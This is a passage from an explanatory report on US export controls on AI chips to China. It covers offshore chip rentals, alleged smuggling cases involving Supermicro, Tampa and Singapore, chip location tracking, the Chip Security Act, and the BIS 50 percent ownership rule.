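This is slightly less than AI-Galaxy's public price for the same number of chips. If the server ran all day, the university paid no visible premium for using a banned chip.

In March 2024 the Suzhou institute of the University of Science and Technology of China asked to rent 500 servers with eight A100s each, or 4,000 chips. A company in Hefei won the contract in April, and Reuters could not find out whose servers it used. BIS added the university to the Entity List in May, citing its work on quantum computing and its involvement in China's nuclear programme. From then on, anyone selling the university an A100 server needed a licence, but the listing did not in itself forbid a data centre abroad from continuing to rent one to it.

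AWS said it complied with all applicable US laws, including trade laws, inside and outside China. It also disputed one of the tenders, in which a vocational college in Fujian had described access to clusters of more than 4,000 A100s. AWS said most of the contract was for skills training and the small cloud portion used no restricted chips. A tender shows what an institution asked for, which may differ from what it got. Zhejiang Lab, another of the four, said it had not gone through with its purchase.

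Some institutions wanted access to finished AI models instead of chips. Sichuan University bought access to OpenAI's models through Microsoft's Azure cloud, and a state-backed chip design centre paid 600,000 yuan for an overseas AWS account to use Anthropic's Claude. Microsoft did not respond to Reuters. OpenAI said it did not support its own services in China and that Azure operated under Microsoft's policies. Anthropic said it did not allow customers in China to use Claude, though at that time it allowed foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies to use it in supported regions. These were the companies' own rules, and an intermediary could get round them by opening an account in its own name.

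### INF Tech's chips in Jakarta

In November 2025, the *Wall Street Journal* traced a much larger rental from start to finish. The customer, INF Tech, is a Shanghai start-up that develops AI for finance and health. It rented 32 server racks in a Jakarta data centre, each with 72 Blackwell chips, for a total of 2,304 chips.

Nvidia sold the chips to Aivres, the California server maker partly owned by Inspur. The sale was domestic, so it needed no export licence. Nvidia said its compliance team evaluates and clears partners before they receive its products. That statement concerns what Nvidia knew about Aivres, but no published account says Nvidia knew about INF Tech.

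Aivres sold the racks to Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison, an Indonesian telecommunications company, for about $100 million, or roughly $43,000 a chip. According to the *Journal*'s sources, as summarised by Tom's Hardware, Aivres had already found INF Tech as a customer, and Indosat bought the racks only after it had a contract with INF Tech. As the exporter, Aivres had to make the usual checks on Indosat, including where its ultimate parent had its headquarters. It had to check INF Tech only for signs of a prohibited use, because INF Tech was not going to receive the servers. Aivres did not respond to the *Journal*.

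The headquarters check depended on which company was Indosat's ultimate parent. ZeroHedge's *How China Grabbed Nvidia Racks Through Secret Jakarta Loophole*, which summarises the investigation, describes Indosat as jointly owned by Ooredoo of Qatar and CK Hutchison of Hong Kong. The US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so if CK Hutchison had been the ultimate parent, Aivres would have needed a licence regardless of who was going to rent the chips. The lawyers' view that the deal was legal makes sense only if Ooredoo was the parent.

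Indosat knew who its customer was. It would have needed a licence to send the servers to Shanghai, but the export rules did not require it to turn away a Chinese customer who logged in from there. Its chief executive, Vikram Sinha, said that all foreign customers, American or Chinese, go through the same regulation, and that Indosat supports those who clear it.

Only INF Tech could be sure what it would use the chips for. Its founder, Qi Yuan, is a Chinese-born American citizen who also heads the AI institute at Fudan University. Fudan representatives reportedly attended the negotiations, although only INF Tech signed the contract. INF Tech said it does no research with military applications and complies with US export controls. Neither INF Tech nor Fudan was on the Entity List.

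Lawyers told the *Journal* that the arrangement was legal as long as INF Tech was not using the chips directly to help China with military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. They reasoned that the chips went to Indosat, which could lawfully receive them, and that INF Tech got a service that BIS did not control. The deal would still have been legal with many more chips, and being on the Entity List would not by itself have stopped INF Tech from renting the chips.

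The condition about weapons and military intelligence is hard to check. Indosat could have asked for a list of users and a description of the models, and Fudan's presence was a good reason to ask who else would log in. Nobody had to ask unless there were red flags. Thea Kendler, a senior export control official under President Biden, told the *Journal* that the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule would have let the government scrutinise the customers. Without it, she said, the government was "pushing it on the companies to do their own due diligence", PC Gamer reported.

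### The scale of offshore renting

INF Tech was a small customer, but in the same month the *Financial Times* reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their latest language models in Southeast Asian data centres, usually on leases from non-Chinese owners. The article, which the Irish Times carried as *China's tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025), relies on two people with direct knowledge. They said offshore training had increased steadily since April 2025, when the US government restricted the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China. DeepSeek, by contrast, trained in China, partly on Nvidia chips it had bought before the bans. None of the Chinese companies responded to the newspaper.

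Tan reports that in December 2025 Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud company $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 Blackwell B200 chips. That is $80,000 a chip, nearly twice what Indosat paid per chip for its racks. The two prices aren't directly comparable, because a rental includes electricity, buildings and staff, but Tencent was plainly committing to more than occasional use. Tan adds that Chinese customers have reserved much of the new capacity in Southeast Asia on contracts of five to seven years, which is probably longer than the chips will stay competitive.

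The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, estimated the total in October 2026. It measured computing power in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same amount. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) gives its figures:

| | 2026 | End of 2027 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|
| Remote access | 1.0 million | 2.8 million |
| All of China's AI computing power | 4.6 million | 8.8 million |
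| Remote share | 22% | 32% |

Under this forecast, chips rented abroad would have supplied 1.8 million of the 4.2 million H100-equivalents China was expected to add, or 43 percent. The institute made the forecast before BIS restricted large rentals in November, so it is now best read as an estimate of what Chinese companies stand to lose.

The numbers are very uncertain. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* compares two other estimates. One adds up shipments, smuggling, domestic production and cloud access to get about 2.7 million H100-equivalents. The other works back from what Chinese companies seem to be running and gets 2.8 million, though its author admits to a lot of guesswork. Both are far below the institute's 4.6 million. China may have added capacity between the estimates, but rented computing power is also hard to count because shipping records show only where the chips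 went.

### Is a rental safer than a sale?

American officials cannot control a chip in Shanghai, but a provider in Jakarta can close a Chinese customer's account in minutes. Some people have therefore defended renting as the safer way to let Chinese companies use American chips. According to Tan, they argue that renting lets the US government see what Chinese developers are doing and quickly reduce their computing power if it becomes alarmed.

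The events of November 2026 tested the second claim. Two days after BIS announced its rule, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said that it "sets everyone back in China" and would probably delay the company's next models (Chan, 2026, *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*). Moonshot AI, a Beijing developer, warned that losing access abroad could stretch the time between its major releases from six months to more than a year. *US Curbs Push Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance From Nvidia To Local Chips* (Slashdot, 2026) quotes a Reuters report that another developer, Z.AI, had fallen behind schedule. Z.AI's delay is weak evidence, since developers miss deadlines for many reasons and the rule was only a few weeks old. But Lau was speaking to investors and had little reason to exaggerate the damage. The US government could not have set Chinese companies back in this way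 if it had already let them buy the chips.

Cutting off access has its own problems. Customers can anticipate it. Four days before the announcement, Reuters reported that Chinese companies were contacting data centres to reserve capacity, though Bot Mutiny's *Chinese AI Firms Are Rushing to Rent Nvidia Chips Abroad, Reuters Reports* (2026) points out that the Reuters report's three sources were anonymous. A cut-off also doesn't affect models that customers have already trained. In March 2025 Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of data, trained models there and planned to take the models home, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report that Fortune (2025) recounts. Malaysia's government said it was checking the report. Tan also argues that the threat works only once. Tencent is now considering moving up to half of its budget for Nvidia chips and rentals to Chinese suppliers,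 and if it does, the United States will have less to cut off.

The claim about supervision has held up less well. Cloud companies could monitor their customers' work, but they generally say that they don't, partly to protect privacy. American intelligence agencies can compel American providers to hand over information about foreigners abroad. Tan thinks that this is probably why Chinese companies prefer data centres in third countries, so supervision is strongest where they are least likely to rent. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in August 2026 BIS's enforcement staff were still compiling a list of the countries where Chinese companies used Nvidia chips remotely. The government would not have needed to compile this list if renting had given it a good view of what Chinese companies were doing. ChinaTalk concludes that officials cannot know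 how China uses this computing power unless providers check their customers.

Opponents of renting argue that a chip does the same calculations whoever owns it, so it makes little sense for the controls to block sales but allow rentals. Renting was also less restricted than buying. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* notes that Chinese companies could reportedly each buy at most 75,000 of Nvidia's older H200 chips under licence, but could rent chips without limit, including Blackwell chips that they could not buy at all.

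Tan doubts that individual renters get enough computing power to matter, and gives INF Tech as the example: its chips could adapt an existing frontier model but were far too few to train a new one. A rough calculation supports this, with a qualification. Suppose that each chip can do 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers, that training achieves 40 percent of this, and that it lasts 90 days:

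2,304 × 2.5 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10⁶ seconds ≈ 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations

Researchers have estimated that OpenAI used about this much computation to train GPT-4, which it released in 2023. The largest training runs now use many times more. So INF Tech could not have matched the leading developers of 2025, but it could have trained a capable model from scratch. Tencent's 15,000 chips in Japan could do about six times as much computation in the same period. Alibaba and ByteDance were already using rented chips for their main models.

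Distance from the chips makes little difference to training. The chips have to exchange data with one another very quickly, but they sit in the same building, and the engineers only have to send in the training data and collect the result. A reader made this point on ChinaTalk in reply to an article that had called rented capacity unsuitable for large-scale training. The reader suggested that China's own restrictions on exporting user data were a bigger obstacle. The *Financial Times* also found that Chinese companies may not take private data out of the country, so they have to customise models on local clients' records in China. This keeps that work from moving abroad and protects it from American pressure, but it does not stop a company from training a general model on public text in Malaysia.

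For training, then, renting out chips is close to selling them while the rental lasts. It is safer only if someone knows who the customer is and acts before the model is finished, and until late 2026 no rule required providers to do this. Nvidia has since tried to do some of it through its customers. In early November it reportedly told cloud companies to earn at least 51 percent of their revenue outside China (Udinmwen (2026), in *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*). This threshold limits a provider's dependence on China but not the amount of computing power it rents out. A company with $10 billion in revenue could still take $4.9 billion from Chinese customers.

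Neoclouds are newer companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. By 26 November, some sellers of Nvidia chips had told them that they would not supply any firm that rented capacity to Chinese companies, according to a CNBC report summarised in *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). A ban on all Chinese customers means the seller doesn't have to judge them one by one, but it still depends on the neocloud knowing whether a reseller in Singapore or Dubai is renting for itself or for a Chinese company.

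## Front companies, smuggled servers and the tracking of chips

Until November 2026 a Chinese company could rent restricted American chips abroad without a licence, but moving the same chips into China required one. Smugglers brought them in without it. On 8 October 2026 Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor for the California server maker Super Micro Computer (Supermicro), pleaded guilty in Manhattan to taking part in a scheme to send servers with Nvidia chips to China. Eight weeks later Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips. Mollman and Feldman (2026), in *Jensen Huang hearing*, report that he said the diversion happened further down the supply chain, after Nvidia had sold its chips to computer manufacturers. His account fits the Supermicro case and a fraud case in Singapore, in which the defendants allegedly lied to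 server makers.

### The Supermicro servers

In March 2026 federal prosecutors charged Sun and two Supermicro insiders with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion of American AI technology to China. The insiders were Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, who co-founded the company in 1993 and joined its board in 2023, and Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a sales manager in its Taiwan office. Prosecutors allege in the indictment that the scheme began around October 2023, according to *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne.

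Prosecutors allege that the servers went to China through a company in Southeast Asia, which Gerut (2026), in *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled*, calls a sham. The manufacturer's books therefore showed a customer outside China. Customer checks normally depend on the seller wanting to know the truth. If the charges are right, two people on the seller's side already knew the servers were meant for China, and a compliance officer who questioned the order would have had to challenge a board member.

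The Commerce Department was looking for the servers by December 2025, three months before the charges became public. An officer came to inspect the servers, which were supposedly in storage. According to the indictment, the servers had already gone to China, and Sun helped stage "dummy" servers in their place and made false statements to the officer. An inspector who only counts machines can miss this kind of substitution.

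Sun's four counts include conspiracies to violate export controls and to smuggle goods. His guilty plea does not establish the guilt of the other two. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he still denied the charges after Sun's plea. *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (Patel, 2026) reports that Liaw's trial has moved from November 2026 to March 2027. Supermicro is not a defendant. It has cut ties with all three men and says the case has not affected its operations.

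### Two orders that failed and a property company in Tampa

In another American case, Tommy Shad English, of Atlanta, allegedly ordered 750 servers for $170 million in October 2023, but the seller stopped the order. About 600 of the servers contained chips that needed a licence for export to China. Prosecutors say that English and two partners, Matthew Kelly and Stanley Yi Zheng, meant to send the servers there and used false end-user certificates that named buyers in Thailand.

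The Justice Department said one company's compliance controls stopped the order. The group then tried to buy another 500 servers, and that deal failed too. Prosecutors did not name the company that stopped the first order or describe what its staff noticed. But the case is evidence that a seller can detect a false end user, even when the customer has prepared paperwork and a lot of money is at stake.

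A seller that refuses an order protects only itself, because the customer can try another seller. If the company that stopped the order had told BIS and other server makers at once, it would have made a second attempt harder. The arrests came 29 months after the first order. By then, court records included more than a dozen of the partners' text exchanges. In one, Zheng allegedly told Kelly to remove every mention of China from a draft sales pitch. Nvidia told Gerut that its own due diligence had led to prosecutions of would-be smugglers, though it did not say whether this case was one of them.

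Officers arrested Zheng on 22 March 2026, and a court held him without bail. Kelly and English surrendered three days later. As of May, the government had until June to decide on formal charges. English's lawyer declined to comment, and Kelly did not respond to Gerut's request for comment.

In Florida, by contrast, prosecutors allege that 400 Nvidia A100 chips reached China through Thailand and Malaysia between October 2024 and January 2025. They say Hon Ning "Matthew" Ho and Cham "Tony" Li set up a fake property company in Tampa as a front. Law enforcement disrupted two further attempts involving ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers with H100 chips and 50 H200 chips. In May 2026 the government was seeking forfeiture of the H200s.

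A Tampa buyer looks like a domestic customer to the seller, so the sale needs no export licence, just as Nvidia's sales to Aivres in California needed none. But a property company has little obvious use for hundreds of AI chips. The mismatch is about as plain as in BIS's example of a bakery ordering lasers, and a seller could have noticed it without tracing the company's owners.

### The Singapore fraud case

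Singapore police began investigating after an anonymous tip-off. In February 2025 prosecutors charged three men with fraud over server purchases, and in July 2026 they charged four companies as well. Three of these form the Aperia Group, and the fourth is Luxuriate Your Life.

*Nvidia chips case* (Chua, 2026) reports that the charges concern what the buyers told Dell, Supermicro and Asus between November 2023 and February 2025. Aperia's chief executive, Alan Wei, its finance chief, Jenny Lim, and its head of sales, Aaron Woon, allegedly said that an Aperia company would be the end user. Li Ming, who controlled Luxuriate Your Life, allegedly told Supermicro that his company would keep the servers and lease them to others. The servers went to Singapore and then to Malaysia, and Chua's account does not trace them further. The authorities think the servers most likely contained items under US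 export controls.

Li's alleged story is hard for a seller to test, because honest compute providers also lease out servers. Supermicro could have asked to see the data centre contract or to hear from the first customers. It would have learned more by asking again six months later, when the servers should have been running.

Wei received nine more charges on 6 July 2026, bringing his total to 11, and he allegedly put more than S$38 million of criminal proceeds into a house (Alkhatib (2026), in *Nvidia chips case*). On 13 November prosecutors brought 41 charges against a fifth person, Shi Bingzhe, a company director. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026) connects his charges with 917 servers, which would hold about 7,300 chips if each had eight, a common number for an AI server. AsiaOne describes the charges as consenting to fraud, while CNA's *Fifth person charged in Singapore over alleged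 fraud conspiracy* (2026) describes them as consenting to money laundering by two companies. All of these are allegations.

Prosecutors in Singapore can charge someone with lying to a supplier, though not with breaking American chip rules. End-user statements prevent little by themselves, because a dishonest buyer will sign anything. But if the buyer lies in one, a shipment that is lawful in Singapore can become evidence of a local crime.

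### How much gets through

C4ADS, the American non-profit that also examined Megaspeed's owners, looked for smuggled chips in public records. Its September 2026 study used Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and corporate data. In the trade data it identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. In the Chinese records it found that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. The sellers, which C4ADS calls "uncredentialed companies", supplied the chips as part of much larger contracts. Most of the buyers had ties to the Chinese government and the defence industry.

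The shipment data are the better evidence of diversion, since they follow goods across a border. A university may have bought a chip that somebody imported before the controls began. Both counts are also very small. The universities paid about $30,000 a chip, and at that price the 50 shipments would have contained

$13.4 million ÷ $30,000 ≈ 450 chips

C4ADS counted only chips that the documents mention explicitly, and it considers its figures almost certainly too low. The method misses smugglers who described their goods inaccurately, which most have good reason to do.

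Estimates of the whole trade are far higher. The best known is from *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a report by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist published by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. They estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips reached China illegally in 2024, with a central figure of 140,000. They relied on indirect evidence, such as press reports of individual deals, and had to assume how much of the trade those reports captured. In July 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that at least $1 billion worth of restricted Nvidia chips had reached China in three months. At an assumed $50,000 a chip, including the server, that is at least 20,000 chips.

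| Evidence | Period | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| C4ADS, purchases by universities and institutes | July 2025 to January 2026 | 56 chips, $1.7 million |
| C4ADS, diverted shipments | 2023 to 2025 | 50 shipments, $13.4 million |
| Florida case (alleged) | October 2024 to January 2025 | 400 chips |
| Supermicro case (alleged) | From October 2023 | $2.5 billion |
| *Financial Times* | Three months of 2025 | At least $1 billion |
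| Grunewald and Fist | 2024 | 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips |

The Supermicro case alone involves $2.5 billion, almost 190 times the value of all the shipments that C4ADS found. At $50,000 a chip, that would be about 50,000 chips. If prosecutors prove that the servers reached China, the low end of Grunewald and Fist's range for 2024 will be hard to believe, unless nearly all of the servers were shipped in other years. However, the charge is a conspiracy to divert servers worth that much, and the value of those that arrived could be smaller.

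Nvidia argues that large systems are hard to smuggle successfully because it gives diverted machines no service or support. The lack of support probably matters more for a rack of 72 chips than for a single server, which a competent engineer can keep running. After Huang's testimony, EconoTimes' *Nvidia Chip Smuggling Suspicions Spur Call for Tighter US Export Controls* (2026) still described the scale of the shipments to China as unknown.

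### Serial numbers and inspections

Better tracking would let officials count chips more reliably. The simplest form is a register of serial numbers. The manufacturer records each chip and its first buyer, and each later owner reports when it sells or moves the chip. If the chip turns up in Shanghai, investigators can start with the last registered owner. Bloomberg did something like this when it traced a rack in a Shanghai data centre to the server maker Gigabyte.

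A chip register can reveal smuggling only if someone checks the numbers on the machines themselves. Reading a label is not enough, because it doesn't show what is inside the box. A chip that holds a secret cryptographic key can prove its identity electronically, so an inspector who asks for that proof will not mistake a dummy for a working server.

Inspectors do not have to check every machine. Suppose that a customer has declared 1,000 servers and that 5 percent of them have gone. If an inspector picks 60 serial numbers at random and asks to see those machines running, the chance of finding at least one missing is

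1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95%

If only 1 percent of the servers are missing, an inspector checking the same sample has a 45 percent chance of finding that one is gone, and would need to check about 300 machines to get back to 95 percent. Sampling therefore works well against a front company that has sent most of its servers elsewhere, but much less well against a real data centre that loses a few.

The inspector has to choose the sample, and the visit has to come at short notice. Inspections also need staff. Gerut reports that the administration has asked for $450 million and 1,077 positions for BIS in fiscal 2027, which would double the workforce for export controls. Even then, BIS could not make frequent visits to every data centre in Southeast Asia.

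### Measuring distance by delay

A chip can also give evidence of its location over a network. A reference server in a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back, and the server measures how long the reply takes. The signature shows which chip answered. The random number prevents anyone from preparing the answer in advance.

The time sets a limit on the distance, because no signal travels faster than light. In optical fibre, light covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so

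maximum distance = (round-trip time × 200 km per millisecond) ÷ 2

Signals travel through fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the answer arrives after 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 10 × 200 ÷ 2 = 1,000 kilometres away. It is probably a good deal closer, since cables take detours and the network equipment and the chip need time to respond. Any delay makes the chip seem further away than it is, so an owner who slows the answer down only makes the chip look more suspicious. Radio links are faster than fibre, at nearly 300 kilometres per millisecond, so a cautious designer would use that speed and set the limit at 1,500 kilometres.

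This works better the farther a chip's stated location is from China. If a chip should be in southern Malaysia and the reference server is in Singapore, a response within 10 milliseconds rules out the Chinese island of Hainan, roughly 2,000 kilometres away, even at the higher speed. A chip that should be in Hanoi is much harder to check, because the city is only about 130 kilometres from the Chinese border. The response would have to arrive within 1.3 milliseconds to show that the chip had not crossed the border, which is possible only if the reference server is close by and the connection is very direct. Vietnam is also one of the transit countries in C4ADS's data.

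A fast answer is therefore strong evidence that a chip is where it should be, but a slow one is only weak evidence that it has moved, because the network may be congested. A chip that never answers may be in China, in a box, or on a private network with no outside connection. Somebody has to follow up these cases, so location checks are mainly useful for deciding where inspectors should go first. In the Supermicro case, servers supposedly in storage would have given no answer, and after a few months that alone would have been a reason to visit.

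The arrangement is secure only if the owner cannot copy the key out of the chip. With a copy of the key, another machine in the right place could answer instead.

### Nvidia's own software

In December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor the performance of their chips across several data centres. The data could indicate which country a chip is in. At the time Nvidia would not say whether the tool could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. By the Senate hearing a year later, Huang was presenting it as a way to detect and prevent smuggling.

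On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require all neoclouds outside the United States to use the Fleet Intelligence tool, so that they could verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits. It also said it would keep checking customers' sites after delivery. The tool uses server data and communication delays to check whether chips are where they should be, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

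The tool covers more than 100,000 data centre chips, but Megaspeed alone had imported about 136,000 by November 2025, so coverage is still limited. The new requirement also would not cover all the smuggling cases. It might have applied to Luxuriate Your Life, which allegedly said it would lease out its servers, but not to a supposed property company in Tampa, which is neither foreign nor a cloud provider. Because customers install the tool themselves, it works against a dishonest customer only if Nvidia treats missing data as a warning and stops further deliveries.

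### The Chip Security Act

A bill in Congress, the Chip Security Act, would make some form of tracking compulsory. Its sponsors introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026. Within a year of enactment, the commerce secretary would have to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips that go abroad. The mechanism would have to make it possible to verify reliably whether a chip had gone to a prohibited destination, as far as practicable.

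The bill defines a mechanism loosely, to include periodic audits at the customer's site as well as software and hardware that report a chip's location. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that one option is enough and that the Commerce Department chooses which. The bill could therefore become law without requiring any chip to report its location. Rehman, a blogger who disclaims any legal expertise, also objects that "periodic" does not mean unannounced, so a customer might have time to prepare, and that a year is too long to wait. The Supermicro inspection suggests that the first objection is right, though the quoted definition would not stop Commerce from making its audits random.

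On 3 December 2026 the bill was still pending. It was one of at least four chip export bills that lawmakers were promoting in November, according to Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026), and Republicans wanted to attach new chip restrictions to the annual defence bill. The full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defence bill by October (Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) quotes Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, who thinks President Trump would have to sign the defence bill with almost anything in it. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group The Alliance for Secure AI, put the chance of at least a couple of the chip measures passing at up to 65 percent.

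### Objections to tracking

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says that the reaction of Nvidia's own representatives in technical discussions was "yeah, of course we can do this" (Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026)). Foster has an interest in the bill, Nvidia put nothing in writing, and it did not respond when MIT Technology Review asked. However, the company has since made a location tool compulsory for a whole class of customers, which it would be unlikely to do if the basic idea did not work. Nvidia has published little about whether the tool can withstand an owner who is trying to deceive it.

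Security is a more serious worry. Any feature that makes a chip respond to an outsider is something attackers could exploit, and foreign customers may suspect that it does more than report a location. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in the H20 chip, and Nvidia denied that there were any. A location check needs very little access. The chip signs a random number, and nobody has to see the customer's data or be able to switch the chip off. This is less reassuring for Fleet Intelligence, which also monitors performance and so collects more than a location check requires.

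Martin (2026) notes in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* that the software is free for customers. Sending a signal also costs almost nothing, so the money goes on reference servers and, above all, on staff to investigate chips that respond late or not at all. Still, a remote check that clears most of a data centre's chips is cheaper than sending an inspector to count them.

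Huang told the senators that not every customer or country would accept the technology. A seller can make it a condition of sale, and buyers of the most advanced chips have few other suppliers, but a government may not want an American company to know where its data centres are. On-site audits by an inspector whom both governments accept would be slower but might be easier to agree on. American officials also have a trust problem, since Nvidia would be checking its own customers. They could reduce it by having BIS receive the signed answers directly.

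Even perfect tracking of chips would not show who was using them. INF Tech, in Shanghai, rented chips that were in Jakarta, where they were supposed to be, so a location check would have found nothing wrong at any point in the contract, whoever was logged in. When Senator Andy Kim pressed Huang about companies that rent out computing power, possibly to customers linked to China's military, Huang replied that those users were "not my customers" and that knowing them was "a real problem for the world, for us".

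## The 50 percent ownership rule of 2025 and its suspension

Tracking can confirm a chip's location but not who owns the buyer. In September 2025 BIS issued the Affiliates Rule, which extended each Entity List listing to foreign companies at least half owned by listed firms. BIS would no longer have to find and name every subsidiary, as it did under the "legally distinct" standard. After six weeks, BIS suspended the rule until 10 January 2027 under a trade truce with China.

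### What the rule covers

The rule took effect on 29 September 2025. It applies to any foreign company that is at least 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by one or more listed firms. Selling to such a company requires the same licence as selling to its listed owners. BIS applied the same test to companies owned by firms on its Military End-User List or by certain people and companies under Treasury sanctions. Stakes held by parties on different lists are added together. In an example from Kharon, which sells ownership data for sanctions checks, a firm on the Entity List and a firm on the military list each own 25 percent of a third company, so the rule covers that company.

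If a company's listed owners face different restrictions, the strictest apply to the company. In BIS's example, one listed firm holds 35 percent of a company and needs a licence for everything, with a presumption of denial. Another holds 15 percent and faces a milder, case-by-case review. The company is subject to the first firm's terms, and would be even if the stakes were reversed.

Restrictions on a listed company can extend to its subsidiaries but never to its parent. BIS's listing of Alibaba's subsidiary Apex in November 2026 did not restrict Alibaba, and would not have done so under the Affiliates Rule either. BIS only advises caution with the parents of listed firms.

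The rule also doesn't cover American companies, so a listed Chinese group's subsidiary in California can keep buying from American suppliers. But a Singapore company held through that subsidiary would still need a licence under the rule's wording, because the group owns it indirectly.

Sellers often know that a listed firm owns part of a customer but not how much. BIS added a red flag for this situation. The seller must find out the percentage, and if it can't, it must get a licence unless an exception applies. A customer therefore gains nothing by keeping its share register secret once the seller knows about the listed owner.

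A seller that knows of no listed owner does not face this red flag, but it still breaks the rule if listed firms own at least half of the customer. Liability is strict, and what the seller knew affects only the size of the penalty. A significant minority stake remains only a red flag. ArentFox Schiff reports that BIS's guidance confirms the rule does not cover companies that listed firms control without owning at least half.

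### How the percentages add up

To apply the test, a seller starts at the top of the ownership chain and works down. For each company, it calculates

counted share = stakes held by listed firms + stakes held by companies the rule already covers

If the result is 50 percent or more, the rule covers the company, and its stakes in other companies count in full at the next step. If the result is lower, those stakes count as zero.

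| Ownership of the customer | Listed firms' economic interest | Counted share | Does the rule apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two listed firms hold 30% and 25% | 55% | 55% | Yes |
| A listed firm holds 50% of a company that holds 50% of the customer | 25% | 50% | Yes |
| One listed firm holds 33% | 33% | 33% | No |
| A listed firm holds 40% directly, plus 49% of a company that holds the other 60% | 69.4% | 40% | Probably not |

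In the second row, the listed firm is entitled to a quarter of the customer's profits (50% × 50%), yet the rule applies because each stake in the chain meets the 50 percent threshold. In the last row, it is entitled to more than two thirds (40% + 49% × 60%). But it owns only 49 percent of the intermediate company, so that company's 60 percent stake in the customer doesn't count. That leaves the listed firm's direct 40 percent stake, which is below the threshold. This last example comes from the law firm Davis Polk, which took it from the Treasury's practice. BIS has not ruled on such a case, but it says it adopted the Treasury's rule.

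Although these results look odd, multiplying the stakes would make the rule easier to avoid. A listed firm that owns 70 percent of a holding company, which owns 70 percent of the customer, has an economic interest of 49 percent in the customer. If that figure decided the matter, the firm could free almost any subsidiary by adding a layer or two of holding companies and selling a minority share in each. Under BIS's rule, extra layers make no difference as long as the firm keeps at least half at every step.

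### The Treasury's rule and stakes below half

The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) has used the same threshold for years, but with heavier consequences. When OFAC blocks a person, Americans must freeze that person's property and stop nearly all dealings with them and with any company they own at least half of. A firm on the Entity List keeps its property and can sell its shares to anyone, so it can reduce its stake in a subsidiary more easily than a sanctioned Russian can sell a company with assets in the United States.

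Some sanctioned Russians have reduced their stakes anyway. The magazine Financial Advisor reports that Oleg Deripaska cut his holding in the aluminium and energy company En+ from 70 percent to 45 percent, and that OFAC then lifted its sanctions on the company, citing the board's independent majority. He did this openly to satisfy OFAC, so it is hard to call evasion. Viktor Vekselberg's case is more doubtful, because Kharon found that past and current managers of his Renova Group had taken over several of his holdings.

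An owner can also reduce its direct stake without reducing its group's total, by moving shares to related companies. The state holding company that owned 50.33 percent of the oil producer Rosneft cut its direct stake to 40.4 percent. According to Offshore Engineer's *No Change to Rosneft Sanctions Despite Ownership Change*, two related companies took 9.6 and 0.33 percent, so the total stayed at 50.33. The Treasury said the change did not affect its restrictions on Rosneft, which it had listed by name.

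Company registers provide better evidence. Nicolazzo and Anastasio (2024), in *Framing and detecting EU targeted sanctions evasion and circumvention techniques*, compared the owners of companies linked to sanctioned Russians in December 2021 and September 2022, and described eight changes of ownership. Most of the owners passed their holdings to relatives, business partners, trustees or companies whose own shareholders were unknown, rather than keeping 49 percent. One politician split a Ukrainian company between two family members, and an industrialist moved a Swiss company to several Cypriot entities, one connected to a relative and the rest under trustees. Eight selected cases can't show how common this is, but they suggest that a lower threshold would catch fewer evaders than one might hope, because someone who uses a relative as the owner has a recorded share of zero.

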